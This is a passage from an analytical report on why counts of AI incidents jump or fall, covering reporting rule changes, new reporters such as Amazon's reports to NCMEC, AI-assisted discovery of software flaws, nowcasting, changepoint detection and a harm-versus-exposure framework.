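The total fell to about 80,000 in 1994, which could have looked like progress against the disease. Much of the 1993 figure was a one-off, because people whose immune cell counts had dropped below 200 in earlier years all became reportable at once. The wider definition therefore caused a temporary spike as well as a lasting increase. It also made counts under the old criteria gradually less reliable. Patients already reported for a low cell count were not reported again when they fell ill, so the number of cases under the old criteria would have declined even if just as many people became ill.

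Hubei, the Chinese province where the COVID-19 pandemic began, reported 1,638 new cases for 11 February 2020 and 14,840 for 12 February, after it widened its definition of a case to include patients diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans without a positive laboratory test. These patients made up 13,332 of the new cases. The other 1,508 had tested positive, slightly fewer than the day before. Many of the newly included patients had fallen ill earlier, so the jump was mostly a backlog that the old definition had excluded. China dropped the separate category about a week later, and the daily figure fell to a few hundred.

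In both cases, officials recorded which criterion each patient met, so anyone could subtract the new cases and continue the old series, at least for a while. That method does not work for the crash order, because under the narrower rule companies no longer file the exempt reports. An analyst must instead remove from the older reports every crash that would be exempt today. This requires knowing who hit whom and whether the damage exceeded $1,000. Teoh and colleagues found that the companies' accounts often describe damage only in vague terms such as "minor", and that nearly all contain redactions.

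## Changes in who reports and how closely anyone looks

The number of reported incidents can also change while the definition of an incident stays the same, because new organisations start reporting or existing ones search harder. Either change alters the probability that an incident is reported. Such changes are often harder to date than a change in definition, because no regulator announces them and sometimes only the company involved knows they happened.

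### A million reports from Amazon

NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, has tracked reports connected with generative AI since January 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, about 22 times the 2024 figure.

Amazon's AI division filed more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Amazon's software compared files in its AI training data with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the company reported the matches. Amazon says that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. They concerned copies of existing images of real children, or files that the software had mistaken for such copies.

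Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reports counted as AI-related because companies had ticked a single box labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. The technical instructions reserved the box for content that the company believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for old images in training data, text prompts that asked for abuse material, and attempts to upload known images to an AI tool.

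In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, or 78 percent. According to Techdirt, a correction the next day said that the total also included attempts to create material. The correction did not mention training data. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. The total was misunderstood until January 2026, when Bloomberg established what Amazon's reports contained.

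NCMEC could not have worked this out from the reports, which included neither the files nor their fingerprints. Amazon had also set its software to accept loose matches, which the company said "yields a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of this only the week before. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that it would lack the information for actionable reports.

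Amazon appeared to be the main source of AI-generated abuse images because it had checked its training data, whereas a company that never checked would have added nothing to the count.

### What remains without Amazon

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the other AI-related reports of 2025. Each figure is a minimum.

| Content of the report | Reports in 2025, without Amazon |
|---|---|
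| User altered or manipulated an abuse file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to tell how | 133,000 |
| User tried to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| User generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |
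| **Total** | **330,000** |

Subtracting 1.1 million from 1.5 million would leave 400,000, but both of those figures are rounded.

AI-related reports from everyone other than Amazon's AI division still grew between fivefold and ninefold in 2025. The range depends on how many of the 30,759 reports the division filed in 2024 had the AI box ticked. If all of them did, everyone else filed about 36,000 AI-related reports that year. If none did, everyone else filed about 67,000.

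Some of that growth may also come from closer searching. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI filed 75,000 of the 105,000 reports that did not come from Amazon. MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material* cites an estimate that OpenAI was reporting 80 times as often as a year earlier, which implies fewer than 1,000 reports in the first half of 2024. More people were using its products, but an 80-fold rise in use within a year is hard to believe, so OpenAI probably also detected or reported a larger share of incidents.

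Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume", relying partly on an NCMEC official who had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent very small numbers of AI-related reports. NCMEC's breakdown two months later fits poorly with that, showing 182,000 reports of users possessing, making or trying to make such material. But 145,000 of these involve someone using an AI tool on an existing abuse file, and only 7,000 clearly concern users possessing finished AI-generated material. The figure for 2025 could be 7,000, 182,000, 330,000 or 1.5 million, depending on the definition.

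Companies also fail to recognise AI-generated files. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the reporting companies flagged just over 11,000. The reporting form had no option to flag files as AI-generated until October 2023, so that year's low figure is a weak baseline.

Amazon could distort the series again in 2026, this time downward. NCMEC says the company's reporting improved significantly in the early months of the year. If Amazon filed 100,000 AI-related reports in 2026 and everyone else's rose by half, to 495,000, the total would fall by 60 percent from the previous year despite the growth outside Amazon.

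One company can do this because so few companies report. More than 2,000 are registered with NCMEC, but only about 300 filed a report in 2025, and five of them accounted for over three quarters of all 21.3 million reports. A single company can have an even larger effect on a narrow category. Amazon's 1.1 million reports made up 5 percent of all reports to NCMEC but 73 percent of the AI-related ones.

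A new legal duty can have the same effect as a new reporter. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required platforms to report child sex trafficking, and their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and calls the new figure "a more realistic reflection" of the problem. The 2025 total was 323 percent above the 2024 total, which implies about 25,000 reports in 2024, when the law applied for only part of the year. One change in the law therefore looks like two years of steep growth. The higher count is still better, because the old figure missed most of the harm.

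### Twice as many software flaws

A software flaw exists from the day a programmer writes it, but it enters the public record only when somebody finds and discloses it, so the yearly total measures discovery. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws for the year, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

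VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model for finding flaws, accounts for only 442 of the year's total, or about 0.4 percent. The rest of the AI-assisted discoveries come from many researchers and firms using their own AI tools.

FIRST, an association of security response teams, found by midyear that vulnerability disclosures were more than 46 percent above its forecast. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) says FIRST attributed this to AI-assisted discovery and structural changes in reporting. FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* adds two causes that FIRST thinks others overlook. Researchers are examining some open-source projects for the first time, and there is more software. Only the growth in software means there are more flaws to find.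 The other causes raise the share of existing flaws that people know about, which improves security if the owners fix them before attackers use them.

A project can also change where its reports go. Since 26 October 2026, curl, a widely used data transfer tool, has taken low- and medium-severity reports as public posts on GitHub and kept its private channel for serious flaws. More than 90 percent of its submissions in recent years were below the serious level. An analyst who counted only private reports would see a drop of about 90 percent.

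### What a steady share of exploited flaws can show

VulnCheck also counts flaws that attackers have used and finds that they remain at about 1.4 percent of all recorded flaws. Because this share has held steady as the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws is increasing too. If AI tools were finding only harmless flaws, that number would stay flat and the share would fall by half. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list in 2026 by mid-November, compared with the 884 it earlier reported for all of 2025.

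The share of recorded flaws that were exploited is steady only within 2026. Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, puts it at 2.7 percent in late 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives 1.9 percent for the first half of 2025. The monthly averages below are calculated from the published totals. The number of flaws recorded in the first half of 2026 is estimated by dividing the 495 exploited flaws by the 1.4 percent share.

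| Period | Flaws recorded per month | Newly exploited per month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 5,900 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 14,500 | 194 | 1.3% |

Until June, recorded flaws grew much faster than exploited ones, as one would expect if people were mainly looking harder. Since July, both have more than doubled. Garrity's judgement in the summer that the effect of AI had been "real but modest" may already be out of date. Some of the later additions could concern earlier attacks that were discovered late, so the jump in July is probably less sharp than it appears in the table.

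VulnCheck calculates the share by dividing the flaws newly found to be exploited in a period by the flaws published in that period. These are often different flaws, so the share also doesn't measure the probability that a flaw will be exploited. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 flaws a month and attackers exploit 2 percent of them, each three months after publication. If publication doubles to 2,000 a month, the flaws exploited in the next three months still come from the smaller, older batches. The share drops to 1 percent for those months and then returns to 2 percent, although the flaws were equally dangerous throughout. For the same reason, a share that holds steady during a surge may mean that the newer flaws are more dangerous than the old ones.

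Garrity reduces this problem by giving every flaw the same amount of time. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were known to be exploited within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Quick exploitation had not increased by June, although many more flaws were available. Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the overall share. With only 14 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 percent.

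The count of exploited flaws also depends on who is watching. In the first half of 2026, six organisations were the first to report 267 of the 495 cases. Garrity links a rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to firms that began assigning many more identifiers to flaws in WordPress plugins. Attacks through flaws without identifiers could not have appeared in the figures.

A second source makes it more likely that exploitation has really increased. In a narrower count, Google found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google estimates growth of almost 100 percent. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to turn published fixes into attacks. If they are right, more disclosure could cause some of the additional harm.

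### AI incidents as a share of AI news

Most AI incident records depend on journalists, whose attention to AI varies over time. Atherton told Booth that the rise in the AI Incident Database partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The OECD's monitor, which automatically counts incidents in the news, was adding about 330 a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Stanford HAI put the monthly figure at 435 by January 2026.

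The OECD team divides this count by all AI-related events the monitor detects in the news. Its talk *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents are increasing but their share of AI-related events is stable. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news".

If newspapers hire more technology reporters, they will cover more product launches as well as more AI failures, so failures will stay the same share of coverage. A stable share is therefore a good reason to doubt that rising media counts alone prove AI has become more harmful. But it is weak evidence that harm is stable, because both the failure count and the total come from the news.

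The OECD says the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI events a day and finds around 10 incidents or hazards among them. Suppose 100 real incidents happen each day and the press covers 10 of them.

| | Real incidents | Share covered | Incidents in the news | All AI events in the news | Incidents as a share of AI events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Press covers everything about AI twice as much | 100 | 20% | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
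| AI use doubles, along with harm and other AI news | 200 | 10% | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Harm doubles, other AI news stays the same | 200 | 10% | 20 | 1,010 | 2% |
| Other AI news doubles, harm stays the same | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

In the third row, twice as many people are harmed but the share does not change. In the last row, the share falls by half because companies announced more products. A denominator that measured use would not have this weakness.

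The denominator also has breaks. It includes events that Event Registry, the OECD's news supplier, tags with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition. As AI spreads into ordinary products, more routine business stories will carry those tags and lower the share. The OECD's switch to language models in November 2024 affected the incident count but not the total, so the share could have jumped at that date in any period the OECD has not yet reclassified.

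The numerator also depends on what is in the news. On 26 February 2026, the monitor recorded South Korea's measures against AI-generated fake news before its local elections as a hazard, and recorded the same campaign by prosecutors and police separately as an incident. Other entries from that week concern a court ruling, a government consultation and Tesla's plans to sell robotaxis in Europe. The count could therefore rise in a month when lawmakers are more active, even if no new harm occurs.

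The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take a growing share of coverage, some take a shrinking share, and others come and go. Those that come and go can spike when an event such as an election puts them in the news.

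A category's share can decline while its number of incidents stays the same. If the monitor records 300 incidents a month and 30 are about privacy, privacy's share is 10 percent. If 100 more deepfake incidents then appear each month, that share falls to 7.5 percent, although there are still 30 privacy incidents. The study describes these patterns as changes in relative media coverage, which is the most the data can support.

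### A few editors and a tight budget

The AI Incident Database depends even more on individual effort. Atherton's 902 new incidents equal more than half of the roughly 1,600 incident IDs it had issued by the end of July 2026. Its blog lists Atherton as the author of every incident roundup since March 2024. Janet Schwartz and Khoa Lam wrote most of the earlier ones. The roundups came out monthly until the summer of 2024, then every two months, and have come out every three months since late 2025.

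With so few people, one editor's choice of where to search can change the series. Between February and April 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe. The database gained 109 incidents in that period, and the largest group was 22 scams, most of which used deepfakes. At least nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and seven of those nine dated from 2023 or 2024. A chart by report date would put those seven in the wrong year, as it would the fake election videos from Kosovo.

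The database's founder had hoped that companies and governments would share the work. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says this has not happened after eight years. Companies know the most about their own failures, though a written record of harm could be used against them in court. Governments have experience collecting reports of security flaws, but a record that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits is politically harder to set up.

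The AIID is also short of money. In January, McGregor (2026) appealed for donations and sponsors in *Funding the AIID*, after hosting costs rose sharply in December. In November, users downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that charitable grants suit routine maintenance and wants long-term support from companies that sell AI compliance services. The first sponsors join for a one-year trial and receive "direct input into the development of the database". Sponsorship could keep the database running, but the mix of recorded incidents could shift if sponsors steer the editors towards incidents that matter to their clients.

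The database added 365 incidents in the nine months to July 2026, or about 40 a month. Suppose one editor accounts for 30 of those 40, then leaves and isn't replaced for six months. The monthly count would fall to 10 during the gap. The year's total would be 300 instead of 480, a drop of 37.5 percent, and a return to 480 the next year would look like a 60 percent rise. The same dip would appear in Stanford HAI's yearly totals, Our World in Data's chart and MIT's tracker, which all draw on the database.

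A new editor could find and add most of the missing incidents later, since news articles usually stay online. But that editor might read different languages or care more about chatbots than about scams, so the recovered incidents would differ somewhat from those the first editor would have found. The AI Incident Database publishes a daily calendar of submissions for each submitter, which an analyst could use to check whether a fall in the count began when someone stopped submitting.

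## Telling a false break from a real one

When a count of AI incidents jumps, an analyst rarely knows whether the cause was a backlog, a new rule, a new reporter or more harm. Nowcasting estimates how many recent incidents are still missing from the record, but it can fail badly after a lapse in reporting. Changepoint detection finds when a series changed, not why, so the analyst also needs to know what was happening outside the data.

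### Estimating the reports still to come

Suppose an agency's reports again arrive in shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent over three months. At the end of June, it has these reports:

| Month of incident | Reported in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Reports so far | Share normally in by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
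| March | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| April | 55 | 33 | 22 | 110 | 100% | 110 |
| May | 60 | 36 | – | 96 | 80% | 120 |
| June | 60 | – | – | 60 | 50% | 120 |

Epidemiologists call this table a reporting triangle, because the missing reports give the recent rows a stepped edge. The complete rows show how fast reports normally arrive. Companies reported 155 of the 310 incidents from February to April, or 50 percent, in the month they occurred. Dividing June's 60 early reports by 0.5 gives an estimate of 120 incidents. Without this correction, incidents seem to fall from 110 in April to 60 in June instead of rising to 120.

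Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. In their example, 4 cases have been reported by a point when 40 percent normally have, so the estimated total is 10. Their method builds on the chain ladder, which insurers use to estimate the cost of claims still to come. To measure uncertainty, they run the method on past dates and compare its estimates with the reports that eventually arrived. On German COVID-19 hospital data, their 95 percent ranges contained the final count 96 percent of the time.

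The delays used to estimate missing reports have to come from the same kind of case. Johnson and colleagues applied the national delay pattern to each age group. Reports about children under five arrived faster than average, so the method overestimated how many were still missing, and its error for that group more than doubled. Delays differ even more among AI incidents, averaging 170 days for vehicles and 17 days for recent deepfakes in the data of Abraham and colleagues. Using a single delay pattern for both would make recent deepfake counts too high and recent vehicle counts too low.

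The estimate for the newest month is the least certain. In their deepfake data, Abraham and colleagues let the correction multiply the latest month's count by up to five, so one extra report could add five incidents to the estimate. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) described nowcasting for AI incidents as "possible! But also super hard".

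### When a lapse changes the delays

Now suppose a partial pause halves the agency's intake in June. The same 120 incidents happen, but only 30 early reports arrive. The method still divides by 0.5 and estimates 60 incidents, half the true number. The pause also delays half of the June reports about April and May incidents, which lowers the estimates for those months too.

| Month of incident | True total | Reports in by the end of June | Estimated total |
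|---|---|---|---|
| April | 110 | 99 | 99 |
| May | 120 | 78 | 98 |
| June | 120 | 30 | 60 |

The method assumes that the delay shares stay the same from month to month, but a lapse changes them. An analyst who knows that intake halved can divide June's count of 30 by 0.25 instead of 0.5 and recover 120 incidents. The agency has to tell the analyst how much intake slowed, because 30 early reports could equally mean 60 incidents at the normal speed or 120 at half speed.

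The error can change direction after the pause. Suppose the agency clears its backlog in July, and 120 incidents continue to happen every month. At the end of August, an analyst re-estimates the delay shares from April, May and June, the last three complete months. Only 41 percent of the incidents from those months (145 of 350) entered the record in the month they happened. Dividing August's 60 early reports by that share gives an estimate of about 145 incidents, a false rise of about a fifth even though reporting is back to normal.

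The same failure occurred with Germany's COVID-19 data. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* describes a project in which several research teams published daily estimates of hospital admissions. Most of their models reduced the error in the uncorrected figures by roughly 80 percent, but all except one assumed that reporting delays were stable. When overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports in November 2021, most of the models gave estimates that were too low. National estimates were also too low after the Easter weekend of 2022. The organisers had posted a warning about Saxony on their website, but they knew about the problem from events in the hospitals.

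Some models allow reporting delays to change. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* describes one that can adapt when the reporting process changes or health authorities become busier. This helps once enough late reports have arrived to show how much the delays have lengthened, but at the start of a pause none have arrived.

Insurers have the same difficulty over longer periods. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) uses simulated claims to show that the standard chain-ladder method averages over changes between calendar years instead of following them, so an actuary would adjust the result by hand. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) compares chain-ladder estimates based on data from 1988 to 1997 with what insurers paid over the next ten years. For the median portfolio, payments were only 70 percent of the estimate. Changes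 in the late 1990s could explain the gap, but chance also played a part, and the comparison can't separate the two.

### How an algorithm dates a break

Abraham and colleagues look for changepoints, the dates at which a series changed, with PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, an algorithm introduced by Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. It divides a series into segments so as to minimise

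total misfit within the segments + *β* × number of changepoints

The misfit can be the sum of squared differences between each month's count and the average of its segment. The penalty *β* is added once for each changepoint.

For example, suppose eight monthly counts are 10, 12, 11, 11, 20, 22, 21 and 21. As a single segment, they average 16 and have a misfit of 204. A break after the fourth month gives averages of 11 and 21 and reduces the misfit to 4, so it lowers the total as long as the penalty is below 200. With a penalty of 1, PELT would also separate the 10 from the 12 and the 20 from the 22, although those differences are probably just noise. With no penalty, it could put a break wherever two neighbouring months differ.

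*A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) points out that the analyst has to choose the penalty beforehand. There are standard formulas for this, some of which use the length of the series, but no formula can determine which changes matter to a regulator. PELT is called "pruned" because, as it works through the series, it discards dates that can no longer be the latest break in the best solution. This saves time without making the result less exact.

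PELT returns only a list of dates, and the date in the example would be the same whether the harm, the reporters or the definition had changed. If an agency pauses for three months and then clears its backlog, PELT will typically find a break at the start of the pause, another at the end and a third when the backlog is gone, even if the number of incidents never changed. This version of the method also fits a flat level to each segment, so it divides a steady rise into steps and reports breaks on dates when nothing in particular happened.

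### Vehicle incidents compared with an official record

Abraham and colleagues tested in April 2026 whether these methods work on press-based AI incident data. They took 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, and compared them with California's mandatory collision reports. Companies must file within ten days, so the official record should depend much less on press attention. For the period from January 2019, the two records gave these results:

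| Measure | Result | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 | 1 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199 | 1 |
| Months placed in the same phase | 15.3% (9.7% expected by chance) | 100% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.062 | 1 |
| Official changepoints also found in the database | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Abraham and colleagues used a scheme modelled on epidemics to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic Mitigated", according to the level of the count and its recent trend. The database and official phases agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. Guessing the official phase from the database would have been barely better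 than chance.

The clearest failure is that the database had no vehicle incident in 46 months, 54 percent of the total, even though Abraham and colleagues state that companies reported at least one collision to California in every month of the period. They classed the 46 months as "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that the label means an absence of evidence, but a reader of a chart would see only a zero.

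Slow reporting doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. The correlation was highest with a shift of two months, but even then it was not statistically significant. The test is limited because one fixed shift can't correct for delays that vary greatly between incidents.

Differences in coverage probably explain more of the mismatch. The database includes crashes outside California and Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising the car, neither of which the Californian record is meant to cover. The database may therefore follow Californian robotaxi collisions somewhat better than the correlation suggests. Abraham and colleagues also give the shared period as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. The correlation is so weak that correcting this error is unlikely to make it strong.

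The changepoints also call for caution. Abraham and colleagues chose the penalty for the vehicle data partly by how well the breaks lined up with known events, so that alignment is poor evidence that the method works. They also link an official break in August 2023 to the suspension of Cruise's robotaxis, which happened two months later, though PELT did find a break close to the suspension when they ran it on Cruise's collisions alone. They cross-checked the database incidents by using a different method to group months by level and trend. The agreement between these groups and PELT's segments was barely better than chance, at 0.025 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They interpret the two results as complementary, but an analyst who had run only one of the methods would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

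### Whether experts do better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know the technology should make the final judgement, with statistics as an aid. In their abstract for a 2026 machine learning conference, they go further and say that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

The paper's expert reading for turning points covered only Californian incident reports and excluded Tesla. The turning points identified were Waymo's first Californian incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash with several injuries in June 2022, and the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to stop operating. The first is too early to compare with the official series. The table compares the other two with PELT's results.

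| Official record, by PELT | Database, by PELT | Database, by expert reading |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | – | – |
| February 2021 | February 2021 | – |
| December 2021 | – | June 2022 (six months later) |
| – | October 2022 | – |
| August 2023 | – | October 2023 (two months later) |
| November 2024 | November 2024 | – |

The experts did worse than PELT by the standard that Abraham and colleagues applied to the algorithm. PELT matched two of the five official breaks to the month. The expert reading matched none exactly and came close to one, which PELT had missed. The official breaks are PELT results, so missing one is not necessarily a mistake. The expert reading also offers an explanation, which PELT can't provide: Cruise expanded in California and then withdrew.

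But the experts already knew the history. Abraham and colleagues describe no outside panel, and one of them, McGregor, founded the database. They deliberately ignored mileage data and company safety reports, but they almost certainly remembered that Cruise had shut down. Finding a famous event in old reports is much easier than recognising a break as it happens.

They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that changes in the number of incidents therefore come mainly from changes in miles driven. This may be true of most robotaxi fleets, but an analyst who assumes it will attribute any rise to more driving, even one caused by a faulty software update.

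A fairer test would use experts who don't know the outcome. They could study several series of incident reports from an unfamiliar industry and write down the dates of any breaks before seeing the official record. Some of the series should contain no break, to show how often experts find one anyway.

### The deepfake break of March 2022

Abraham and colleagues also applied PELT to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No official record exists for comparison. They adjusted the counts for Google searches for "deepfake" and the popularity of eight open-source tools, then looked for breaks in what remained. PELT found the main break in March 2022, although the raw count surged only in 2023. They write that the break coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

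Neither tool seems to have existed then. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 28 May 2023 as the creation date of Roop's code repository and 17 August 2023 as that of FaceFusion's. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of deepfake tools, gives June and August 2023. Both tools therefore appeared more than a year after the break. They may well have contributed to the surge in 2023, and Abraham and colleagues elsewhere describe Roop as the tool that set off that year's "viral explosion".

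The date of the break also depends on the settings Abraham and colleagues chose. Changing how quickly the popularity of old tools is assumed to fade moves the break to February 2022, though in one check that kept the original rate, it stayed in September 2021. A lower PELT penalty produces five segments instead of three, with the main jump in January 2023. Even the latest of these dates is four months before Roop. The lower penalty also adds a final segment, starting in February 2025, in which the adjusted level returns almost to its long-run average. Their conclusion that the shift is irreversible therefore depends partly on the penalty.

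Changes at the database could have contributed to the break. McGregor and colleagues reported that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database more than doubled in 2022. More editing that year could have raised the recorded number of deepfake incidents even if the real number had stayed the same. But the rise from 0.3 incidents a month before the break to an average of 6.5 afterwards is too large for a modest change in editing to explain. Abraham and colleagues accept that no adjustment can completely separate an increase in harm from closer attention by the people who submit incidents.

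### Checking a jump step by step

An analyst can check the possible causes of a break in order, starting with those that can be checked using only the agency's own records. Suppose an agency received 100 reports in June and 260 in July, and companies normally report incidents in the month they happen.

| Step | July count |
|---|---|
| All reports filed in July | 260 |
| Remove 70 reports about earlier months | 190 |
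| Remove 30 incidents that qualify only under a new rule | 160 |
| Remove 40 other incidents from a company that had never reported before | 120 |

On a comparable basis, incidents rose by 20 percent, not 160 percent. Making the adjustments in sequence also avoids subtracting an incident twice. If the new company had filed 50 reports about July, 10 of which qualified only under the new rule, subtracting 30 and then 50 would have removed those 10 twice and left 110 instead of 120.

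**Redrawing the count by event date** moves a backlog of reports to the months when the incidents happened, which can change the direction of a trend. In Bavaria, the estimated number of people falling ill with COVID-19 levelled off from around 20 March 2020, while daily reports were still climbing rapidly, according to *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*. But an event-date chart can hide a real rise in the newest months. If only half of all reports normally arrive in the same month as the incident, a real increase from 100 incidents to 130 first appears as a drop to 65. Comparing July's count at the end of July with June's count at the end of June avoids this, unless the delays have changed.

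The analyst should check whether definitions, thresholds, deadlines, forms or sorting software changed near the date of a jump. Finding a change doesn't prove that it caused the jump, because some change will almost always turn up. Abraham and colleagues list 22 laws, standards and company policies on deepfakes between September 2019 and February 2025, about one every three months. Few of them concern reporting, but reporting changes could be just as frequent. Regulators may also widen a rule because harm is increasing, so a new rule and a real rise can coincide. The analyst should therefore subtract only the incidents that the new rule added, as in the table, and leave the rest of the jump unexplained.

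One test is to drop new reporters and count only the organisations that reported both before and after the jump, which removes cases like Amazon's million reports to NCMEC. This gives the wrong answer when a company is new to the record because its product is new. If the company in the example launched a robotaxi service in July, its 40 crashes were real additional harm, and the comparable count is 160 instead of 120. One company can make a large difference, as in California, where Cruise reported 6 to 8 collisions a month before its suspension and almost none afterwards. The analyst needs to know when a new reporter began operating as well as when it began reporting.

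Deaths and serious injuries are harder to overlook than minor harm, so a jump that appears only among minor incidents suggests more thorough reporting rather than more harm. However, severe cases are often too few to reveal a moderate rise. A change from 10 severe incidents a month to 12 would fit a real 20 percent increase, but when the average is 10, about 30 percent of months will have 12 or more by chance.

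Severe cases can also stay level during a real increase in milder harm. When the Omicron variant replaced Delta, a smaller share of infected people needed hospital care, so anyone who looked only at hospital admissions would have underestimated the spread of the virus. Severity labels can be wrong as well. Abraham and colleagues found that none of the 75 vehicle incidents were labeled "severe", although they included fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. The label came from a field about impact on national security.

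**An independent source can help show whether a break is real.** The best ones rely on different people and different rules, such as hospital records for a rise in reported injuries. In the six months after the Cruise suspension, the AI Incident Database shows slightly more vehicle incidents, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavy press coverage, while Cruise's collisions in the official record fell to nearly zero. An analyst with only the database might have thought that robotaxis had become more dangerous, when in fact one of the largest fleets had just left the road.

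A second source can also make a real rise look false if it covers the harm badly. An analyst checking a rise in Californian collisions against the AI Incident Database would have found no incidents in more than half of the months. Before treating that absence as evidence, the analyst should check whether the source recorded earlier increases that everyone accepts as real. Even a good source may confirm the number of incidents without explaining it. *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, by Alam, Zhang and colleagues, used a language model to analyse 970 of the Californian reports. The reports scored 0.97 for the broad circumstances of a crash but only 0.48 for the finer details, so they show what kind of crash happened much better than how the vehicles came to collide.

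## Separating more harm from more use

Even after an analyst rules out a false break, a rise in AI incidents may mean only that people are using AI more. Mengesha and colleagues proposed distinguishing wider use from more dangerous systems by estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. Of the three factors that determine the number of reported incidents (exposure, harm rate and reporting probability), this method estimates the first two and assumes that the third stays the same.

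### Asking a countable question

The method starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. In one example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The wording of the question determines both what to count and what to divide it by.

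The analyst then looks for the best available evidence on harm and exposure. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. Tier 2 is an estimate the analyst combines from partial sources, and tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the case falls into tier 4 and the analyst abstains. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

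The two trends together give one of four labels:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure growing** | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure shrinking** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

If the direction of either trend is unclear, the case cannot be classified. The labels describe trends rather than amounts, so a harm labeled "mitigating" can still affect more people every year.

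### Chatbots and self-harm

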